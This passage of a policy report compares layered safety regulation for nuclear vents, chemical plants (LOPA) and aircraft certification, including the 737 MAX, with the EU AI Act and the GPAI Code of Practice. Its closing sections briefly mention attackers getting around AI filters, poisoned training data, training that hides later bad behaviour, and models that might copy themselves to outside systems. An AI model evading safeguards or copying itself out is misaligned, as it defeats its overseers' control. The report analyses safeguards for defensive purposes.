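| Total | −1,250 | −14,778 | +353 |

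(The middle column adds up to −14,788, slightly different from the total the staff printed.)

On best estimates, the filtered vent would return about eight cents for every dollar spent. Accidents would have to be about twelve times as likely for it to break even. The tenfold increase in the last column was near the top of the plausible range, at roughly the 95% confidence level. The gain of $353,000 in that column also depended on the price of the filter. Some outsiders expected filters to cost $30 million to $45 million, and at $30 million the gain becomes a loss of about $14.6 million.

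The size of the release mattered as much as the frequency of accidents. In one pessimistic simulation, the pool and the water sprays caught little of the radioactive material, and the economic damage reached $33 billion. Preventing a release that large would be worth $11.6 million per reactor, even using the best estimate of accident frequency. A similarly pessimistic estimate of the health benefit adds $2.8 million, bringing the total to $14.4 million, close to the roughly $16 million that the filtered vent would cost to install and run.

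### Why the staff still wanted filters

The NRC staff admitted that the numbers alone did not justify filters, but recommended them anyway after weighing eleven considerations they could not express in dollars, the first of which was defence in depth. The NRC had concentrated on preventing meltdowns in these reactors, although the containment would probably fail if one happened. The layers also depended on each other. At Fukushima, the crew's failure to relieve the pressure in the containment had made it harder to pump water into the core.

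Operators might also be more willing to open a vent if they knew a filter would catch most of the radioactive material. Most countries with similar containments had installed filters or planned to, so American plants could buy proven equipment. The calculations left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, even though three had melted down in the same accident at Fukushima.

That last point is a real gap in the calculations, which a better analysis might have filled with at least a rough estimate. The staff's appeal to uncertainty is less convincing, because they had already tested a much higher accident frequency and then listed doubt about the frequency as a further reason. They also assigned no weight to any of the eleven reasons. Together, the reasons had to be worth nearly $15 million per reactor, or about $460 million across all 31, to make up the shortfall, and the analysis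 does not show whether they were.

### The industry's alternative

The nuclear industry wanted a performance-based rule. Each plant would show how it would keep radioactive material inside with water, sprays and careful venting, and would add a filter only if its own analysis showed it was needed. Maria Korsnick of Constellation Energy Nuclear Group argued for this at the NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013). Korsnick said that the first priority after a meltdown is to cool the molten core, because otherwise the core can break through the containment, and the gas then escapes by a route that bypasses the filter. Korsnick also told the commissioners that the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the industry's approach.

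Korsnick also rejected a vent that operators could leave open. Pressure inside would eventually fall below the pressure outside, and air would flow in and form an explosive mixture with the hydrogen. Operators would instead have to vent six to eight times in the first 24 hours.

Korsnick was right that a filter cannot replace cooling, but a plant could have both, and the staff's recommendation already assumed that operators could add water. The industry's plan also depended on people operating the vents repeatedly during a severe accident, which the crew at Fukushima had been unable to do. Korsnick proposed an independent power supply for the vents, with manual operation as a backup. The staff expected a performance-based rule to take at least several years longer, because the NRC would first have to decide how much radioactive material each plant must hold back and how the plant could prove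 that it would.

### Stronger vents, but no filters

In March 2013 the commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters at once. According to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, Allison Macfarlane voted for the order; George Apostolakis, William Magwood and William Ostendorff preferred to pursue filtering through the slower process of writing a rule; and Kristine Svinicki opposed filters. Macfarlane said a visit to Fukushima had influenced her vote, according to a news report excerpted in SEJ's *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*.

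Svinicki had explained her doubts a year earlier. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question*, which criticizes her position, paraphrases it as a belief that a filter would be useful only if more went wrong than ever would at an American reactor. It argues that exactly the same things would have to go wrong before anyone needed a vent, and that Svinicki had voted for vents. This overlooks that the 2012 vents were meant to help before the core was damaged, while a filter is useful mainly afterwards, when more has gone wrong.

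The Commission did order the stronger, unfiltered vents. The NRC's *All Operating Boiling-Water Reactor Licensees With Mark I And Mark II Containments* (2013), the order that followed in June, called them a "cost-justified substantial safety improvement". On the staff's best estimates, however, the vents' costs exceeded their quantified benefits by $1.25 million per reactor. The Commission justified the difference by citing unquantified benefits, and named defence in depth as one of the most important. So the commissioners accepted the staff's kind of argument when the shortfall was $1.25 million, but wanted more analysis when it was nearly $15 million. They never said how large a shortfall defence in depth could justify.

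### The analysis that ended the matter

Two years later the staff no longer wanted filters, and Satorius (2015) gave the commissioners the reasons in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*. More detailed work had lowered the estimated frequency of core damage from a long power cut. Plant owners also planned to pump in outside water to cool a molten core, as part of complying with the vent order. The water would prevent many containment failures even without a filter.

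In the new analysis, the filters failed the first of the two tests, which required a substantial gain in safety. In the accidents that the staff modelled, radiation would cause no early deaths, and an individual's risk of dying of cancer later was less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. Since the plants already met the goal, a filter could not improve safety enough to pass the test. Satorius added that filters would cost far more than they were worth.

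Filters did better on measures outside the safety goals, such as how much land would become uninhabitable and how many people would have to stay away from home. Satorius noted that most countries were requiring filters at the majority of their plants, apparently because they considered it enough that filters would reduce the harm from a severe accident. The NRC multiplied that reduction by the small chance of an accident, which can lead to the opposite decision from the same engineering facts.

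The staff planned to write the vent order and the outside water into a permanent rule. In August 2015 the commissioners refused to put either in a rule and kept only the existing order. The office of Senator Edward Markey (2015), a long-standing supporter of filters, reported a 3–1 vote, with Commissioner Jeff Baran dissenting. Markey objected that the NRC would not even ask the public about filters.

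The Commission had meanwhile become stricter about arguments without numbers. Senator James Inhofe and others complained that the staff still relied on them too heavily. The NRC replied in *Responses to Requests for Information* that staff should use such arguments only in limited cases, when they lacked the methods or data to calculate. It also confirmed that both tests in the backfit rule still applied.

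The NRC had dropped one safeguard partly because of another, adding water, that its order did not specifically require. At a September 2015 meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2015), Robert Beall of the staff confirmed that a plant could in principle satisfy the order with a sufficiently tough vent and no added water, though he expected every plant to add water. When a committee member asked how the agency would check a plant's plans for doing so, Beall could not say and referred the question to colleagues.

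### What a cost test does to layers against the unknown

Much of the argument for filters was that they would help if the analysts had missed something. A calculation based on best estimates leaves out this benefit because it treats the estimates as correct. Regulators who rely on such a calculation will therefore tend to reject a layer whose main purpose is to help when the estimates are wrong.

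A regulator could account for the doubt by averaging over possible errors, as Ord and colleagues recommend for safety assessments. If there were a 10% chance that accidents were ten times as frequent as the staff thought, the expected benefit of a filtered vent would be 1.9 times as high, or about $2.5 million, still far below the cost. For a 10% doubt to justify the filter, the true frequency would have to be about 110 times the estimate. That would mean a severe accident somewhere among the 31 reactors roughly every 15 years, far more often than American experience suggests. Doubt about frequency alone was therefore not enough to justify requiring filters. The pessimistic simulation was a better reason, since it suggested that a filter's benefit might nearly equal its cost if the water caught much less than expected.

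But a defence-in-depth argument that doesn't estimate how much protection a new layer adds can justify almost any requirement, because each extra layer gives some protection if the others fail. The staff's reasons would have supported a $45 million filter as well as a $15 million one, and perhaps a second filter behind the first.

A break-even calculation partly avoids both problems. It shows how wrong the estimates would have to be for the safeguard to be worth its cost, and officials then judge whether an error of that size is believable. The NRC staff included a graph of this kind in 2012, but they based their recommendation mostly on the list of unquantified reasons.

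### How far the case carries over to AI

An AI regulator would also have to evaluate safety layers that are useful mostly because they compensate for unknowns. A developer could argue, as the nuclear industry did, that other safeguards make the proposed one unnecessary. For example, if the regulator accepts identity checks as a reason not to require a second filter, it should make those checks compulsory, since voluntary measures can lapse.

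The NRC drew on decades of research to estimate accident frequencies. An AI regulator has no comparable data on biological attacks, but it can still calculate how likely a catastrophe must be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the chance without it is more than one in 5,000 a year. Experts may disagree about whether the real chance is higher than that, but that question is narrower than whether the model needs more defence in depth.

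Deliberate misuse weakens the comparison further. The staff's 2015 risk analysis left out sabotage and terrorism, which made the accident frequencies easier to estimate, but an AI regulator concerned with weapons would have to account for attackers.

The filters also failed the test partly because people near a reactor can leave. The releases in the staff's models came late enough for an evacuation, so a filter would have prevented little immediate harm. An engineered pathogen would be harder to escape because people could carry it with them. A safety layer against that kind of harm might pass the test, even at a similar price.

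The backfit rule also covers equipment that may run for another 25 years, and rebuilding part of an old reactor is expensive. AI developers replace their models much more often, so a regulator could apply a new duty only to the next model and avoid most of the cost of changing existing ones.

Legislators would still have to decide whether AI law should include an equivalent of adequate protection, a level of safety a regulator must secure whatever it costs. The first vents at the 31 reactors fell into that category, so the NRC did not have to show they were worth the money. Without such a category in AI law, every new layer would have to pass a cost test, including layers that protect against the worst disasters, for which estimates are least reliable.

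## How chemical plants count layers and aircraft rules forbid single failures

Nuclear regulators never settled how much layering is enough. Engineers at chemical plants calculate how much each hazard needs and add protection until they reach a target. Aircraft regulators set numerical targets too, and they prohibit any design in which one failure could cause a crash.

### How a safeguard earns credit

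Chemical engineers assess layers of protection with a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one accident at a time, such as a tank overflowing, and estimate how often something could start it. They then multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. If the result is above the target frequency, the plant needs more protection. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces LOPA to the 1990s, when the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it with Dow and other companies.

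LOPA relies on the product rule, so it works only if the layers fail independently. Engineers therefore give a safeguard no credit until it passes four tests, which the professional body Engineers Ireland lists:

- It is specific to the hazard. A relief valve sized for a slow rise in pressure earns nothing against a runaway chemical reaction.
- It is independent, so the performance of other safeguards doesn't affect it.
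- It is dependable, which means that it works as often as the calculation assumes.
- It is auditable, which means that staff can inspect and maintain it on a schedule.

A safeguard that fails one of these tests may still be worth having, but it counts for nothing in the calculation.

Suppose the pressure controller on a vessel fails once in ten years, and the vessel will burst if nothing else stops the pressure from rising. An alarm alerts an operator, who fails to respond correctly one time in 10. A relief valve fails one time in 100. The expected number of bursts per year is

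0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 0.000005 a year, or one burst in 200,000 years, the existing protection falls short by a factor of 0.0001 / 0.000005 = 20.

The company could close that gap with a safety function: a sensor detects the dangerous pressure and a controller automatically shuts the process down. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, grades such functions by safety integrity level. The levels for a function that acts only when something goes wrong are as follows.

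| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Cuts accidents by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A factor of 20 requires a level 1 function, but the engineers also have to specify that it fails no more than one time in 20. A function that fails one time in 11 is also level 1, and with it the vessel would burst almost twice as often as the target allows.

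LOPA is mostly rationalist, in the sense the NRC's advisers used, because it requires layers only until the plant meets its target. In principle, one safeguard that failed one time in 20,000 could replace all three in the example, although that would be a level 4 function, which process engineers generally avoid. IEC 61511 also has a structuralist element, because at level 3 it normally requires equipment that still works after one hardware fault, even if the calculated failure rate is low enough without that tolerance.

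### How the sums go wrong

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling failed. Chambers, who works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a typical tank on which one gauge both guides the filling and sets off the high-level alarm, so the alarm will not sound if the gauge sticks.

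The pressure vessel would have the same weakness if its alarm took its reading from the controller's own faulty sensor. The alarm would then earn no credit, the vessel would burst 0.001 times a year, and the gap would grow from 20 to 200, so the company would need a level 2 function.

Even when the alarm earns credit, engineers may not claim that it fails less often than one time in 10 unless its gauging system conforms to IEC 61511. Keeping the rating modest limits the damage if it turns out to be wrong.

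Analysts can also miss ways an accident could start. Chambers lists five for the fuel tank, including a stuck gauge and a ship that pumps too much fuel. Another is staff opening the valves to the wrong tank. If they do this once in 200 deliveries and the depot takes 50 a year, it will happen about once every four years.

Chambers has reviewed many studies that considered only one cause, or considered several separately and designed for the worst one. Suppose three different faults could each overpressurise the vessel once in ten years, and the alarm and relief valve protect equally well against all three. An engineer who analysed them separately would find a gap of 20 each time and install a function that fails one time in 20. But together the three faults would burst the vessel three times as often as the target allows. Chambers recommends adding the frequencies of the causes before calculating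 the gap, which here would be 60.

After Buncefield, the official investigators recommended high-integrity protection against overfilling and asked industry to assess its safety systems by agreed methods, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*. *Buncefield UK fire and explosion* reports that 15 LOPA studies of fuel tanks produced inconsistent results, which worried the regulator. HSE asked a group of industry and government specialists to standardise the method, and the group had to address almost every input, from the target to the chance that a vapour cloud would ignite. The result of a LOPA calculation can therefore depend heavily on who does it, even when it looks exact.

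Independence is also rarely complete. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent but share electricity, cooling water or parts of their instruments. LOPA gives such layers no credit, as *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* (2015) explains, whereas the beta-factor model would give them some. LOPA's strict rule undervalues real protection, but it helps regulators because nobody has to estimate the overlap and companies that want the credit have a reason to separate their layers properly.

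### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

No American regulation requires chemical plants to follow IEC 61511, but the standard gains legal force through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety management rule. The rule covers plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, and employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In a letter to the standard's publisher, OSHA (2000) accepted an earlier American standard for safety systems as one such practice. *OSHA endorses ISA 84 standards* reports that the agency later accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as well.

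An employer may choose another standard, or write its own if it reflects good practice. Under OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), inspectors presume a violation if the employer departs from an applicable "shall" in its chosen standard, though the employer can explain why its own approach is good practice. Inspectors make no such presumption about a "should". The industry committee's choice between the two words therefore determines, in effect, whether an employer has to justify a departure.

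This arrangement lets specialists update the details without new legislation, but it gives industry a large role in writing its own obligations. OSHA tells its inspectors to report standards that appear to have become less protective, and it has sometimes concluded that published guidance no longer reflected good practice.

The American rule also has an important gap, because the standard that OSHA accepted in 2000 covers how to design and maintain a safety system but lets the employer decide whether a process needs one. OSHA sets no accident target either. If the company in the example had chosen a target of 0.0001 a year, its vessel would have passed without a shutdown function.

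British law places a broader duty on operators of major hazard sites, who must "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, as HSE's *Human Factors Delivery Guide* (2016) explains. This duty comes from the COMAH regulations, which put the European Union's Seveso directive into British law. EU countries have equivalent rules. HSE uses IEC 61511 as a benchmark of good practice when it judges whether a company has complied. According to HSE's *Discipline guidance*, a site that used a standard not currently recognised as relevant must justify that choice in its safety report.

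HSE expects operators of older plants to compare their equipment with the current standard and adopt its measures as far as is reasonably practicable. About half of the standard's provisions concern management, so operators must also test safety functions regularly and control any changes to them, as HSE's *Functional safety* sets out.

British companies have less freedom than American ones to set a lenient target, because the law requires them to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Chambers recommends setting the LOPA target at that level. The regulator can then challenge the target as well as the equipment.

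### One crash in a billion hours

Section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations covers nearly all equipment on large passenger aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote it in August 2024, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the new text. Manufacturers must sort possible failures by how much harm they would do, and worse failures must be rarer. The rule describes the limits in words, and the FAA's optional guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives numbers for them.

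| Class of failure | Effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

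The figure of one in a billion dates from the design of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted a new design to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults in ten million hours. Because it was hard to add up every hazard on an aircraft, they assumed that 100 failures could each cause a catastrophe and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

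Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, says the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such failures and each only just met the limit, the total risk would be three times what the British regulators intended. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records, and does not treat it as a forecast of accidents.

No manufacturer could test a part to this standard, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. This is the main reason for keeping a separate ban on single failures. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the aircraft would survive. They can then reach the required figure by combining parts whose failure rates they can measure. If two independent parts each fail about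 once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour roughly once in a billion hours.

The combination works only if the parts are independent, and the FAA requires the manufacturer to prove that they are. It defines a single failure as any failure, or any set of failures, that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". Two identical pumps with the same design flaw would count as one part. The American test for older reactors is less strict, and such a pair of pumps could pass it.

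The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out. Manufacturers cannot use probability calculations to claim this exception. Some equipment has its own rules. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for it to define scenarios for testing the lighting against the general rule.

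In 1970 the FAA accidentally removed the ban on single failures from the general rule while adding an explicit one to the rule on flight controls. Manufacturers kept following the principle everywhere else. The 2024 amendment restored the general ban, and the FAA expected almost no extra cost because European rules and industry practice already required it. Existing good practice makes a mandate look less beneficial, as in the nuclear industry, but it can also make the mandate very cheap.

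### Failures that nobody notices

A backup may fail without anyone noticing, leaving an aircraft with only one working protection. After a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed when a thrust reverser opened in flight, the FAA ordered a third lock on the reverser, so that three failures would have to coincide, instead of two, for it to open in flight.

The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical and otherwise keep them as brief as possible. If a hidden failure combined with one other failure could destroy the aircraft, manufacturers must also show that further protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed one in 1,000. Once the hidden failure has happened, the chance of a catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.

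Suppose a lock fails silently once in a million hours. If mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, the chance of an undiscovered failure stays at or below 1,000 × 0.000001, or one in 1,000. The combination must still meet the limit of one in a billion, so the second protection can fail no more than about once in a million hours.

The FAA required "fault tolerance" in this part of the rule, whereas the European text requires "redundancy". The FAA worried that manufacturers would think "redundancy" meant they had to install a duplicate part, when a monitor that reveals the hidden failure might work better.

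### How the 737 MAX passed

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with an automatic system called MCAS. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The evening before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. In March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

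The rule on flight controls already required that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, and FAA guidance for other systems followed the same principle. But Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, and the requirement does not apply to major failures. Boeing chose that class because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In effect, it counted the pilots as a reliable safety layer when deciding whether the aircraft needed a second technical one.

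The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with a faulty sensor. A false reading also set off a stall warning and made the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit show different readings, so the crews had several alarms to interpret at once. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share that finding with the FAA.

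The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf, which American law allows. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge it. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development, and the documents it gave the FAA did not fully reflect the change. The panel also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured the employees who did the FAA's work. The House committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy as well as the FAA's weak oversight. It also faulted the regulatory system itself, because officials had approved the aircraft as compliant.

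The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stop if they disagree, and limited it so that pilots can always overpower it. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. As the same law instructed, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 asking manufacturers to document technical details, how systems can fail, and how quickly pilots respond.

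The restored ban on single failures would not by itself have stopped MCAS, because Boeing could still have classified the system the same way. The new guidance is better because manufacturers should check their assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists, and should not use crew action in place of proper design. But they can still treat a correct crew response as certain if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. The ban therefore still depends on judging correctly which failures are catastrophic, and someone independent of the manufacturer must be able to challenge that judgement.

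### What each method needs to know

| | Chemical plants (LOPA) | Large aircraft (section 25.1309) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | The company, with the regulator able to challenge it in Britain | The FAA, for every manufacturer |
| Minimum number of layers | None, if the calculation meets the target | No single failure may cause a catastrophe |
| Main data | How often accidents start and how often each safeguard fails | Failure rates of parts, and evidence that they fail independently |
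| Human response | Has an estimated failure rate | Judged adequate or inadequate, without a number |
| Software | Evidence about how engineers developed and manage it | Evidence about how engineers developed it |

Chemical plants need data that is easier to collect than the data aircraft manufacturers need. Engineers who want 95% confidence that a shutdown function fails less than one time in 20 need only about 59 tests without a failure. Aircraft manufacturers must calculate their extremely small failure probabilities from the failure rates of individual parts, so a mistake about whether those parts fail independently matters much more.

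LOPA is also more cautious than aviation rules about relying on people. Suppose an aircraft sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours and crews fail to recover one time in 10. LOPA would predict one crash per million hours, a thousand times the rate aviation rules allow. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. Any estimate would be rough, but it would have shown how much the safety of MCAS depended on pilots.

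Neither method has a good way to measure software failure. A valve wears out at a rate engineers can observe, whereas a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it allows manufacturers to rely on "development assurance", a planned effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished program. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the work must be. IEC 61511 likewise sets rules for how engineers specify, check and modify their systems.

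A careful process makes errors less likely, but it does not measure how often the software will fail. It can also produce a program that correctly implements a bad specification. Boeing's MCAS software worked as designed, but the design was flawed. The FAA expects manufacturers to check both that the requirements are right and that the program meets them. Checking the requirements again depends on people questioning their own assumptions.

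Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules that engineers write, fit both methods poorly. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program back to a requirement, but they cannot do this with the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, so much of the usual evidence for development assurance is missing.

It is also hard to list the ways a general-purpose model could fail. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts dangerous changes in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter, such as giving a false alarm or missing a real danger. A learned system with an equally narrow job might also have a short list of failures, but a model that writes code and operates other software does not. That makes LOPA hard to apply, because each analysis must start from a defined accident.

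AI failure rates are also less stable. A relief valve that fails one time in 100 will probably fail about as often next year if staff maintain it, but a model's error rate can change when its developer retrains it or its users ask new kinds of questions. Attackers make this worse by searching for requests that cause errors. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, so meeting its limit of one in a billion doesn't show that an aircraft can withstand deliberate attacks.

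Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, so if two filters built from them both failed, the FAA's definition would probably treat that as a single failure, and LOPA would give the second filter no credit. Both methods still work for a conventional safeguard around a learned system, such as a fixed limit on an AI agent's spending, because engineers can specify and test the limit without predicting what the agent will do.

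## What AI laws, codes and company policies ask for now

The main AI laws of the European Union and the American states require developers to manage their risks but mostly let them decide how many safeguards that takes. One provision of EU law sets a minimum of two checks, but only for identifying people from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Aircraft rules, by contrast, forbid manufacturers to rely on a single protection against a crash, and chemical engineers add protection until they reach a target.

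### European rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

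The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, add controls for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

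Suppose a company sells software that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. The company caps the dose the software can order, and tests show that the cap works. Article 9 then gives the company little reason to add an independent alarm, because the cap has apparently removed the risk. If the cap left some danger that the company couldn't design out, the article would require a further control where appropriate. The rule is rationalist in the sense that the NRC's advisers used. It requires more protection when the analysis shows a remaining risk, but contains no separate protection against a mistake in the analysis. It also covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, whereas layers are most useful against unforeseen failures.

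The provider has a good deal of control over the analysis. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, but the article doesn't specify them. The provider is also the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must consider how the Act's requirements interact when applied together. An official who doubted the provider's judgement could use this requirement to ask whether two safeguards share a weakness, though the article doesn't mention independence between safeguards.

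The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, comes closer to layering. It requires high-risk systems to be designed and developed so that people can effectively oversee them. Oversight is particularly for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which makes it a backup to the technical measures. The overseers must be able, as appropriate, to spot anomalies, override the system's output and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

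From December 2027, a high-risk system will need both technical safeguards and human oversight, which in practice are often two layers. But no article explicitly requires the provider to show that the overseer could still prevent the harm if the technical safeguards failed. At the waterworks, an operator with a stop button is a second layer only if the operator can notice the wrong dose without relying on the software's own display. Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

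Under Article 14, an organisation using a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks reduce one reviewer's influence on the other, but both could still confirm the same false match if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

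The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Even so, the rule shows that legislators can require a specific number of checks when they know which mistake they want to prevent and who could catch it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* mentions redundancy but doesn't require it. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and states that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could therefore answer a demand for a duplicate system by showing that its single system is robust. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, includes a section on redundancy and backup plans, but it is only guidance.

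Article 15 is firmer about attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider's technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate," measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The list resembles the one in the American cyber security rule for nuclear plants, but "where appropriate" gives the provider much more room to omit a step.

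### The duty on general-purpose models

A different part of the Act, *Article 55*, applies to the developer with one filter if its model is among the most capable. The article covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale risks from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. These providers must test their models, including by attacking them, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and intrusion. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

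The article is binding but very general. A developer must mitigate the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon, but the article doesn't specify whether one filter is enough.

Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they comply with the Act, though following the code is not conclusive proof. Those that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code could shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice.

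### What the European code requires against misuse

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to implement safety measures that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter gives eight examples, including filtered training data, input and output filters, training a model to refuse, and access for vetted users only, but leaves the choice of measures to the signatory. It sets no minimum number of safeguards against misuse and never uses the term "defence in depth".

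A developer could therefore sign the code and rely on one very good filter, as long as it could justify the remaining risk. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for mistakes in the risk assessment and for the possibility that someone will get around the safeguards.

How much that helps depends on how the company calculates the margin. Suppose it accepts two failures per 1,000 dangerous requests and applies a tenfold margin, so it uses only filters rated at two failures per 10,000 or better. A filter rated at one failure per 10,000 would qualify. But if there is a 10% chance that it actually fails once in ten, as in the earlier example, its expected failure rate is about 0.0101, five times the rate the company accepts. A tenfold margin doesn't protect against a rating that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.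 A company that based its margin on the chance of such a mistake would find the single filter inadequate, and the code's wording favours that approach. But the code gives no formula, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to argue the point with each company.

Under the code, signatories must also test a safeguard more broadly and deeply if their decision to release the model depends more heavily on it, so a company with only one filter would have to test it especially hard. The European code thus makes relying on one safeguard alone harder to justify, whereas the NRC's Part 53 forbids it. As the earlier calculation showed, though, replacing a second layer with more testing is demanding.

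The word "appropriate" could also push companies towards layering. The code defines it by reference to best practice and the state of the art, and defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. If all the leading developers combine filters, identity checks and monitoring, the AI Office could argue that a single filter is no longer appropriate. American inspectors hold chemical plants to industry standards in a similar way, but those standards contain detailed clauses, while AI developers have no agreed text on how to combine safeguards. The code also recognises equal or better results by other means, so a developer with one exceptional filter could argue that it is enough.

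### Independent people and protected weights

The European code uses "independent" to describe people and organisations. An independent external evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Signatories must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. They may also proceed without these evaluators if a proper search finds nobody suitable, but they must then take the additional uncertainty into account.

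Outside evaluators are more likely than the company's own staff to notice that two filters miss the same requests. But no measure in the code requires anyone to show that safeguards fail independently, though some of its reporting duties could indirectly reveal when they don't. A company must tell the AI Office about the limitations of its safeguards. The code gives the example of training that makes later bad behaviour harder to identify, in which case one safeguard weakens another. After a serious incident, the company must also report any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

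The code comes much closer to defence in depth in its measures against theft of model weights. Its appendix lists 25 security objectives, each with a default way of meeting it. Signatories must keep a register of every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt them, restrict access and check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them. They must also isolate models that might copy themselves to outside systems, install systems to detect intruders, and keep a security team ready to respond. A thief who stole an employee's password would still face several other barriers.

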